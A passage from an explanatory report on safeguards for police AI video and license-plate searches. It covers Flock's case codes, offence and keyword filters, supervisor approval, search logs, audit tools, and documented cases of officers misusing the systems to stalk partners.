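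CNIL also inspected eight towns and sent formal notices to six, according to its *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024). Whether video analysis software can legally be used on a town's cameras depends on who wants the result and why. Municipal police may search recordings to answer a request from a judicial investigation, but not on their own initiative. Towns may count pedestrians and bicycles if they tell the public, but they generally may not use the software to detect offences or gatherings on the street in real time.

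CNIL based its decision on the ban on biometric identification and on the commitments and risk assessments that the ministry had sent late or not at all. It did not rule on purpose limitation itself. The French rules still restrict purpose more tightly than the directive requires, because they tie each use to one investigation. A French detective would need a magistrate's permission to search for a man in a red jacket, even though the AI Act's main duties probably would not apply to that search. The permission is for using the software in that case, not for particular search terms.

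### Who may search, and how widely

Software can also limit a search before it runs. Flock's limits are the best documented, partly because its critics have examined them closely.

The first limit on searches is who has an account. Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* describes access as based on role and purpose, and the police department decides which of its staff get in. Since August 2026, all users have also had to pass a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, according to Langley. These controls keep out people without accounts and make stolen passwords less useful, but they don't stop approved users from searching for private reasons. In August 2026, the police in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed employees accused of looking up friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras, as Rankin and Lauer report. The criminologist Ian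 Adams told them that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen such "curiosity searches".

The operator can then narrow the search to part of the camera network. Flock advertises filtering by camera zone, but the benefit depends on whether the department requires operators to use the filter. The earlier search of 10 cameras for two hours covered about 1,670 tracks and returned about two wrong clips. The same search of 100 cameras for a whole day would cover 200,000 tracks and return about 200 clips of people unconnected with the burglary.

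A compulsory limit on area and time improves the search results, protects passers-by, and makes it difficult to follow one person around a city. It doesn't stop a narrow search with a bad purpose, such as searching an hour of footage from the door of one clinic. It can also exclude footage of a burglar if the witness gives the wrong street.

The vendor's software sets some limits that the department can't change. Flock Safety told California agencies that they can no longer share data with federal or out-of-state agencies, even by mistake, and that Flock can't enable such sharing either. As long as Flock keeps the software that way, this should prevent a repeat of the Mountain View case, in which a setting opened the city's data to federal agencies.

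### Reasons, case numbers and offences

Flock's plate search prompts officers for a reason, a case number or both. EFF analysed logs from June 2024 to October 2025 and found hundreds of plate searches whose stated reasons used terms for Romani people, including slurs, often without mentioning any suspected crime. Those reasons should have stopped the searches, but none of the thousands of departments whose systems were searched appears to have flagged them.

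It also accepted entries that gave no real reason for the search, as Tsui (2026) reports in *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock And Putting 'LMAO,' 'WEIRD KID,'*. The ACLU objects more generally that officers can easily misreport the purpose of a search.

Flock's answer is to require a case code that a department can check. It introduced the code as an option in July 2025, and Langley says the results from participating agencies were promising but gives no figures. By the end of 2026, every police search must carry a code from the department's own records system. Officers can bypass the rule in an emergency, but the software flags each bypass for an administrator to review. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the change as the first time Flock has required a case number for every search.

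A code from the records system is harder to invent than a phrase, and a false one leaves a record that a supervisor can check against the case file. But the code shows only that a case exists. To detect that a search for a woman in a green coat had nothing to do with a burglary involving a man and a ladder, the software would have to compare the query with the burglary report, and Flock has not announced such a check. A strict rule would also block some useful searches made before a case exists, such as one for a confused elderly man whose daughter has just phoned, so there is an emergency bypass for them.

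Offence filters limit what other agencies may search for. Since December 2025, California officers have had to pick an offence type from a menu based on national crime-statistics categories. In August 2026 Flock announced that any city could choose which offences outside agencies could search its cameras for. In Langley's example, one city lets another search its cameras for a stolen vehicle, a missing person or a violent crime but not for immigration enforcement.

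The city that owns the cameras controls the filter, so an outside agency can't switch it off. Councils can therefore share cameras for murder investigations without sharing them for everything, which several of them wanted when they debated their contracts. However, the filter relies on the outside officer to choose the right offence, and it doesn't apply to the city's own police. It may also be too coarse, since "burglary" covers both the detective's two-hour search near the alley and a search of a month of footage from every camera in the city.

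The trade magazine Security Management pointed out that many of the August changes will work only if customers enforce them. Chuck Wexler, who runs a research group for police leaders, made a similar point to Rankin and Lauer, saying that department policy was more likely than company changes to strike the right balance.

### Blocked terms and warnings

One set of Flock's filters checks the stated reason for a plate search. According to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025), if the reason concerns immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the software excludes every network that has the relevant filter on, but the search can still cover other networks. Administrators choose whether to turn the filter on, except in states whose laws clearly prohibit such searches, where Flock applies it automatically.

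According to the same article, the software doesn't store or log blocked queries. That keeps drivers from ending up in a record of forbidden searches, but a police chief can't find out who keeps attempting them, and outsiders can't measure how well the filter works.

FreeForm checks the description itself. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that it returns no results for specific slurs, sexual innuendo or people's names. If a query might touch on speech, religion or assembly, which the First Amendment protects, FreeForm warns the officer that a superior will receive the search if the officer proceeds. Thomas also wrote that queries such as "Star of David" and "Japanese flag" should return nothing, so it is unclear which searches about religion Flock refuses and which it allows after a warning.

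The evidence from outside the company doesn't settle this either. WIRED reconstructed the police interface and found blocks on some terms for race, ethnicity and religion, TechRadar reports. Flock denies that anyone can search by such attributes, according to Jalopnik. But the police searches that 404 Media reviewed two months before WIRED's report sometimes mentioned race or signs of a person's politics. Officers may have typed those queries before Flock added the blocks, used words that the blocks don't cover, or continued past a warning. Flock could resolve the question by publishing the date of each rule and the share of test queries that it catches. Its one public example is the demonstration in Dunwoody, Georgia, where the software blocked "Star of David" and allowed "cowboy hat". Those two queries are very little evidence of how the software handles the thousands of ways to describe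 a person.

Verkada also prohibits search terms for race, ethnicity and nationality, as well as subjective descriptions, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search*. Subjective descriptions presumably include "suspicious". Verkada explains that its model was trained on internet data and may return offensive results. It uses OpenAI's moderation tools, among others, but keeps its restrictions loose enough for the search to remain useful.

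A warning is weaker than a block because the officer can continue. It probably works best on someone who typed a careless phrase without thinking about how it would look to a superior. The screen that officers must accept before using Flock's search also makes them responsible for their searches, which may deter some officers. The vendor writes these messages and can soften or remove them.

### Filtering words and filtering meaning

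Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*, called the blocks on immigration and reproductive-care searches "keyword filters". A simple keyword filter compares the typed text with a list of words. It reliably catches the listed words and takes almost no computing power, but it misses synonyms and misspellings and blocks harmless searches that contain a listed word. For example, a filter that refused "white" would stop an officer from searching for a white van.

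A vendor can use a language model to assess the whole phrase instead, allowing "white van" but blocking "white man". The search model could do part of this itself by comparing the query's embedding with embeddings of forbidden descriptions and blocking queries that are too similar. The vendor would still have to choose a similarity threshold, and a stricter one would block more legitimate searches.

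Even a filter that understood every sentence perfectly would have trouble with neutral descriptions that stand in for a protected trait. Suppose 5% of the people who pass a camera belong to a religious minority, and 40% of them wear a particular garment that only 1% of other people wear. A search for the garment returns people in these proportions:

```
share in the minority = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.68
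```

About two thirds of the people in the results belong to the minority, although the query names only clothing. If the vendor blocks the name of the garment, it also blocks the search for a robber who wore one. Both searches use the same words. They differ in whether a witness described a particular person near a particular crime, which a filter that checks only the text cannot detect.

The location and time of a search can also stand in for a trait, as in the earlier example of the camera opposite a mosque. If an operator clicks on a person in a clip and asks for similar tracks, there is no text to block. The Next Web reports that Flock's OS Investigate can also start from a pattern of movement instead of a description. To limit searches like these, a vendor would have to restrict the operation, the area or the user.

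### Approval before the search

If an officer proceeds past Flock's warning, the sensitive search goes to a superior for auditing, and its emergency rule also flags a search for later review. The August announcement does not require a second person to approve a search before it runs. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice told Rankin and Lauer that this leaves "the fundamental problem" in place, because officers decide whom to search for and when, and he thinks judges should. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) also calls for requiring at least a warrant to search a vehicle's past movements.

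A second person who reviews a search request can judge things a filter can't, such as whether the description came from a witness and whether a month of footage is excessive for investigating the burglary of a ladder. But the reviewer knows only what the applicant reports, and a supervisor under pressure to solve the same burglary may not ask many questions. A judge is more independent than a supervisor but slower.

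Approving every query would also take a lot of time. If a department runs 60 searches a day and a supervisor spends five minutes on each, approval takes five hours. If those searches belong to 12 cases and the supervisor approves each case once, as French magistrates do, it takes an hour, but nobody examines the individual queries.

The controls give different results on four of the searches discussed so far:

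| Search | Blocked terms | Narrow area and time | Prior approval tied to an offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a ladder, near the alley, on the evening of the burglary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| White woman in a grey shirt, near a robbery at four o'clock | Possibly refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Man in a coat", opposite a mosque, Friday at noon, no crime reported | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
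| A former partner's coat, every camera, for a month | Allowed | Refused | Refused, unless the officer invents a case |

Blocking search terms works worst here. It allows the two abusive searches and may stop a legitimate one. It does catch an officer who types a slur, though, and it works in a shop where nobody supervises the person searching. A narrow scope fails only in the mosque case. Prior approval gives the right result every time if the approver is conscientious and the officer honest, but it is the most expensive.

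A department could require higher approval for larger searches. A detective with a case number might search ten cameras for two hours without asking anyone, but need a supervisor's approval to search the city for a day and a judge's to search it for a month. Most burglary searches would then run without delay, and supervisors could concentrate on the few that cover hundreds of thousands of people.

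Such thresholds protect people only if the department can't quietly change them. EFF asks what would stop Flock from reversing its August reforms. A city can partly guard against that by writing the limits into its contract. In France, the code of criminal procedure requires a magistrate's permission, so a software update can't remove that requirement, even if it adds a new feature, as BriefCam's did.

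## Logging searches and auditing the logs

A dishonest officer can run a search by inventing a case number, or run one for a private purpose by typing a harmless description. The query log lets someone discover this afterwards, but it protects people only if someone reads it.

### What a useful log holds

Flock keeps search histories and audit logs for FreeForm. Have I Been Flocked's *Agency Records* lists the fields found in released logs. They include the operator's name, the time, the networks and dates searched, the reason, the case number, any text prompt, and the moderation result. The list has no field for the clips returned, which ones the officer opened, or which version of the model ranked them.

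A full entry for the burglary detective might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Detective 2214, own login | Whether this person works on the case |
| Time of search | 10 March, 09:42 | Whether the detective was on duty |
| Exact text | "man in red jacket carrying ladder" | Whether the witness said this |
| Cameras | The 10 nearest the alley | Whether the area was wider than necessary |
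| Footage covered | 8 March, 18:00 to 20:00 | Whether the hours fit the witness's account |
| Stated reason | Burglary, with a case number | Whether the case exists |
| Results shown | 20 clips, with identifiers and scores | Who else the search brought up |
| Clips opened or exported | 6 opened, 1 exported | What the detective looked at and kept |
| Software | Model version and ranking settings | Whether a repeat search would be a fair comparison |

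An auditor who compared the log entry with the case file could conclude that this search was proper, because the case is real and the search's words, place and hours match the witness's statement.

The auditor couldn't be certain from the log entry that the detective ran the search, because someone else could have used the detective's login. In Indianapolis, an officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. The entry also omits anything the detective did outside the software, such as photographing the screen. It doesn't show whether the exported clip contains the burglar, or whether the search missed him in another clip.

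The model version matters if someone questions the result later. Suppose a defence lawyer asks in June why the search brought up her client, and the vendor replaced the model in April. The same query may now return different clips. The force may also have deleted the footage by then, so the log would list clips that no longer exist, apart from those the detective saved.

An auditor also has to trust that nobody has changed the log. In *Secret Searches*, van Pelt compared Flock logs that several agencies had released for June 2025. A search of the national network should appear in the log of every agency that takes part, but the logs together held 1,907,643 distinct records, and the largest single log held only 382,998. Some of the gap comes from redaction, because the campaign site counts a search twice if one agency shortens "Investigation" to "Inv". Van Pelt also found the same searches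 listed under different organisations or operators, which redaction doesn't explain. A chain of digital fingerprints, like the one in Rochester's body-camera system, would let an auditor detect an altered record.

### Why a description is harder to audit than a plate

Because a plate number identifies one car, an auditor can count how often an officer searched for it, look up the owner, and check whether the owner is, for example, the officer's former wife.

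An officer using footage to follow a former partner on foot could type "woman in green coat" on Monday, "female with brown ponytail" on Tuesday and "person with white dog" on Wednesday. The searches are all different, and each one resembles an ordinary police query. The officer could also click on her in one clip and ask for similar tracks, which leaves no search text.

If an officer used the search system to follow a woman, the clips the officer opened would reveal it, provided the log recorded them. But an auditor would have to watch the clips to notice the same woman in them, and software could find her only by comparing the embeddings of everyone who appears. The audit tool would then also be tracking her from camera to camera. Checking which locations an officer searches is less intrusive. An officer who repeatedly searches the two cameras nearest one address, with no case there, stands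 out whatever search terms the officer used.

Victims who were on foot can't check for themselves either, because Have I Been Flocked looks up searches by license plate. Text prompts are also rare in the site's records. In one set of 5.7 million released records, about 795,000 had a case number and 127 had a text prompt.

### What the law requires

Article 25 of the EU's police-data directive requires police systems to log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. The log of a consultation must show its justification, its date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted the data. Searching footage would ordinarily count as consultation. The article doesn't expressly require the log to include the text of a query or its results, but an auditor could hardly judge whether a search by description was justified without seeing the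 description.

The UK copied this rule into section 62 of its Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the duty to record a justification, so police forces now have to log only the date, the time and, as far as possible, who made the search. The government estimated that this would save officers 1.5 million hours a year. A recorded justification could help expose misuse even though an officer with a bad motive was unlikely to enter it, because an investigator could compare a false reason with the case file.

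Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, Article 12 will require remote biometric identification systems to log the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act would not normally require these records when someone searches for a man in a red jacket.

The United States has no federal law on plate-reader logs. Thirteen states require police to audit their officers' plate-reader searches, according to New York University's Policing Project, cited in a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). At least eight have made misuse a crime. WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands* reports that Washington, Oregon, Kentucky and Connecticut all passed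 plate-reader laws within a year, each with some kind of auditing requirement.

California's statute requires each record of access to include the date and time, the plate number "or other data elements" used in the query, the username and the purpose. A typed description of a car should count as one of those other elements. Virginia's 2025 law has a similar list and requires an internal audit at least every 30 days, but it exempts the audit records from the state's freedom of information act. Neither law covers a search of ordinary street video for a pedestrian.

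### Who noticed

Christopher Goodson, the Florida officer, is accused of tracking his estranged wife's car. He allegedly ran 280 of his 717 searches in September 2025, more than nine a day, according to the document described in WSB-TV's *Affidavit*. He gave reasons such as road rage, theft and drug possession, but investigators found that his wife had never been part of a criminal investigation.

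Goodson's department learned of the searches on 10 August 2026, about 23 months after the first one, because he told his supervisor. His wife had texted him that the Washington Post had contacted her for a story. The department then counted the searches by querying the log, which had recorded them all along but which no one had checked until after the Post's inquiry.

Other cases came to light in different ways:

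| Case | Searches | Time before exposure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police chief in Braselton, Georgia, following a former girlfriend and her daughter | About 600 | Over a year | The woman, who looked up her plate in published logs |
| Milwaukee officer following a partner and the partner's ex | Nearly 180 | Two months of searches, then an unknown gap | The victims, also in published logs |
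| Sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, searching for his wife's car | Hundreds | A few months after the cameras went live | A lieutenant who ran the system |
| Texas deputy searching for a woman who had had an abortion | 2 | Weeks | Reporters reading other agencies' logs |
| Florida wildlife officers searching for immigration authorities | Dozens | Unknown | Reporters using public records |

The Braselton case should have been easy to spot. Van Pelt's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* reports that the police chief's released records covered 2,707 searches for just 42 plates, with four different reasons, and that he searched for one plate 411 times. But the chief himself would normally have acted on a warning. Georgia's state investigators arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

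East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle* reports that a lieutenant in Idaho read the search log and found many searches marked as tests. The sheriff said he had been checking the system's reliability. He resigned, but the state attorney general brought no charges, partly because Idaho had no separate offence of misusing a plate reader.

In the last two rows of the table, unlike in the stalking cases, nobody was hiding the purpose of the search. The Texas deputy entered "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason, according to the activist compilation *Documented Misuse*. The deputy's own department had no cause to flag a search it had chosen to make. The search became public because it covered more than 83,000 cameras and so also appeared in the logs of agencies in other states, and people could request those logs. The wildlife officers'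 searches also came out through public records. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* points out that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has no Flock contract, so these logs are one of the few places where its use of the network appears.

The Post counted at least 50 officers who allegedly misused surveillance systems, including 46 who used Flock and others who used competing systems. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. The newspaper confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about two weeks.

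Two counts of misuse cases differ on how the cases come to light. The Institute for Justice found that only a few of its dozens of stalking cases began with an internal investigation, and that most surfaced when victims complained. WDRB's broadcast partner InvestigateTV reviewed more than 70 cases of all kinds and found that most were attributed to internal audits. Part of the difference comes from InvestigateTV's wider scope, since an officer who looks up a cousin's car leaves no frightened victim to complain. The word "audit" may also cover reviews that a department ran after someone else raised the alarm, as in Goodson's case. The searches were easy to count once someone tried, but it could take years before anyone had a reason to. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Hall County Flock audit exposes more unauthorized searches* reports that one deputy in Cherokee County, Georgia, allegedly misused the system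 from October 2023 to December 2025.

### Software that flags and locks out

Flock's Audit Assistance, released in April 2026, is meant to shorten that delay. It continuously monitors searches and flags patterns that are unusual for an agency, according to Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). Examples include repeated searches for one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night, and one plate searched under several case numbers. An administrator at the agency then reviews the flagged activity.

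Auditing has exposed misuse by police in Georgia. Albany's department fired five officers, Savannah's police said they learned of their misuse cases through auditing, and Techlicious reports that the Bibb County sheriff credited it with uncovering the conduct of three former deputies.

About a third of Flock's police customers had switched the tool on by August, and Langley says it will be compulsory for all of them by the end of 2026. He also announced a lockout that automatically suspends an account when its activity meets set criteria, until an administrator has reviewed it. The Post's report on the same announcement, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), describes the lockout as still under consideration.

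A lockout stops a stalker after the tenth search instead of the seven-hundredth, but it also locks out some honest officers. Suppose a department has 200 users, four of whom misuse the system, and the software flags three of the four along with 2% of the others. It locks seven accounts, about four of which belong to people who did nothing wrong. An administrator can sort out seven cases in a morning, but the department needs someone on call in case one of the accounts belongs to a detective looking for a missing child at 3 a.m.

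The tool will still have weaknesses when it is compulsory. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, and chiefs are among the officers accused of misuse. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will press for agency-wide audits or outside supervision. The tool may also miss bad habits that are common in a department, because it looks for departures from normal use. A former officer in Niceville, Florida, who pleaded no contest to misuse charges, told the Post that nearly everyone there used the system improperly, although his chief said an audit had found no one else.

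Flock keeps its flagging criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them. Without an independent evaluation, a department's internal affairs unit could run a rough test by asking ten officers to imitate a stalker's searches, using volunteers' plates, and counting how many the software flags. The software would probably flag fewer if the officers typed descriptions instead, because the published examples of suspicious patterns mostly involve repeated searches for the same plate.

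### Reviewing a random sample

A department without such software, or with doubts about it, can have a person check searches picked at random. If a share p of all searches is improper and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one improper search is:

```
chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If 1% of searches are improper, the chance that 100 randomly chosen searches are all proper is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A review of 100 searches therefore has about a 63% chance of finding at least one improper search.

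Atlanta gives an idea of how low the rate might be. The police there audited 115,578 Flock searches from 2026 and flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07%, for further review, as Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reports. The table compares the two rates:

| Searches reviewed | If 1% are improper | If 0.07% are improper |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 7% |
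| 300 | 95% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 50% |

The 0.07% of Atlanta's searches that were flagged is not a measured rate of misuse. The city said that a flagged search didn't necessarily break any rule, and an audit can also miss searches that did. If 1% of the city's searches, about 1,156, had been improper, the 79 flagged would include at most 7% of them.

If an auditor checks 100 searches and finds none improper, the true rate of improper searches could still be nearly 3%, which in Atlanta would mean about 3,400 searches.

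The formula also holds only if the auditor can recognise every improper search from its log entry. Goodson entered reasons such as "theft", so one of his entries drawn at random would have looked ordinary. If the auditor recognises only half of the improper searches, the chance of catching one in a sample of 100 falls from 63% to 39%. Vague reasons make improper searches even harder to recognise. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that in Norfolk, Virginia, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, and that nobody noticed one officer repeatedly writing "la la la la". A reviewer who draws "inv" has to look for the case, and there may not be one.

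Sorting the logs works much better than sampling them for catching misuse like Goodson's. An auditor who listed each officer's most-searched plates would have found Goodson's wife's plate at or near the top of his list within minutes. Sampling is more useful for misuse that doesn't show up as repeated searches, including most improper searches by description. A sensible department would do both, and would ask the officer for the supporting paperwork on every search in the sample.

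### Publishing the logs

Outsiders have done much of the auditing with released logs. The Institute for Justice credits reporters with exposing officers in Indiana and Florida after noticing odd patterns in public data. The victims in Braselton and Milwaukee needed a public site because they could hardly ask the officers' own departments.

A log of searches is also a list of the people police were looking for. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that a handful of departments released logs without hiding the license plates, exposing millions of search targets and many active investigations. Publishing a log may harm a witness, victim or patient more than the search did.

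In the summer of 2026, Flock removed the searching officer's name, the plate and the free-text reason from the network log, which records searches of an agency's cameras by other agencies. Flock told WDRB that activists had used released logs to identify undercover officers, and that nearly 200 police leaders had complained. Only the searching officer's own agency now holds the full record. If a deputy repeated the Texas search today, other states' logs would not contain the words that exposed it.

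Publishing the logs can also make them less informative. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a police intelligence centre in the Houston area advised officers to "be as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searches because the public might obtain the logs. Vague entries protect investigations from outsiders but also hide misuse from the department's own auditors.

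More than 1,500 agencies, about a fifth of Flock's police customers, publish a summary through the company's transparency portal. Van Pelt writes that the portal leaves out operator names, case numbers and text prompts by default, so a resident can't tell whether the local police search for people at all. Released logs can also be heavily redacted. According to Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, a log released by Dunwoody, Georgia, contained 606 searches by an account called "Flock Intelligence". More than 80% of them were typed descriptions, and asterisks covered every field that would identify the operator.

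Much of the conflict over plates would disappear if agencies replaced each officer and each plate with a code that stays the same throughout the log. Readers could see that officer 17 had searched 411 times for car 4 without identifying either. The codes would have to be random. If they were calculated from the plates with a standard hash function, a computer could hash every possible plate within minutes and match the results to the log.

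Codes don't work as well for descriptions. "Woman in green coat with a walking frame", together with a camera outside a clinic and a time, could identify her to her neighbours, but an auditor needs those details. The European approach suits these searches better. Article 25 limits the use of logs to checking lawfulness, self-monitoring, data security and criminal proceedings, and requires police to give them to the data-protection authority on request. An outside body can then read the full entry, with the clips, without publishing it. However, the authority has to ask for the logs, and CNIL looked into BriefCam only after journalists had reported on it.

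When a case closes, police could also write directly to the registered owner of a car they had searched for repeatedly, to tell them about the searches. Such a letter would have reached Goodson's wife. After a search by description, police usually wouldn't know whom to write to.
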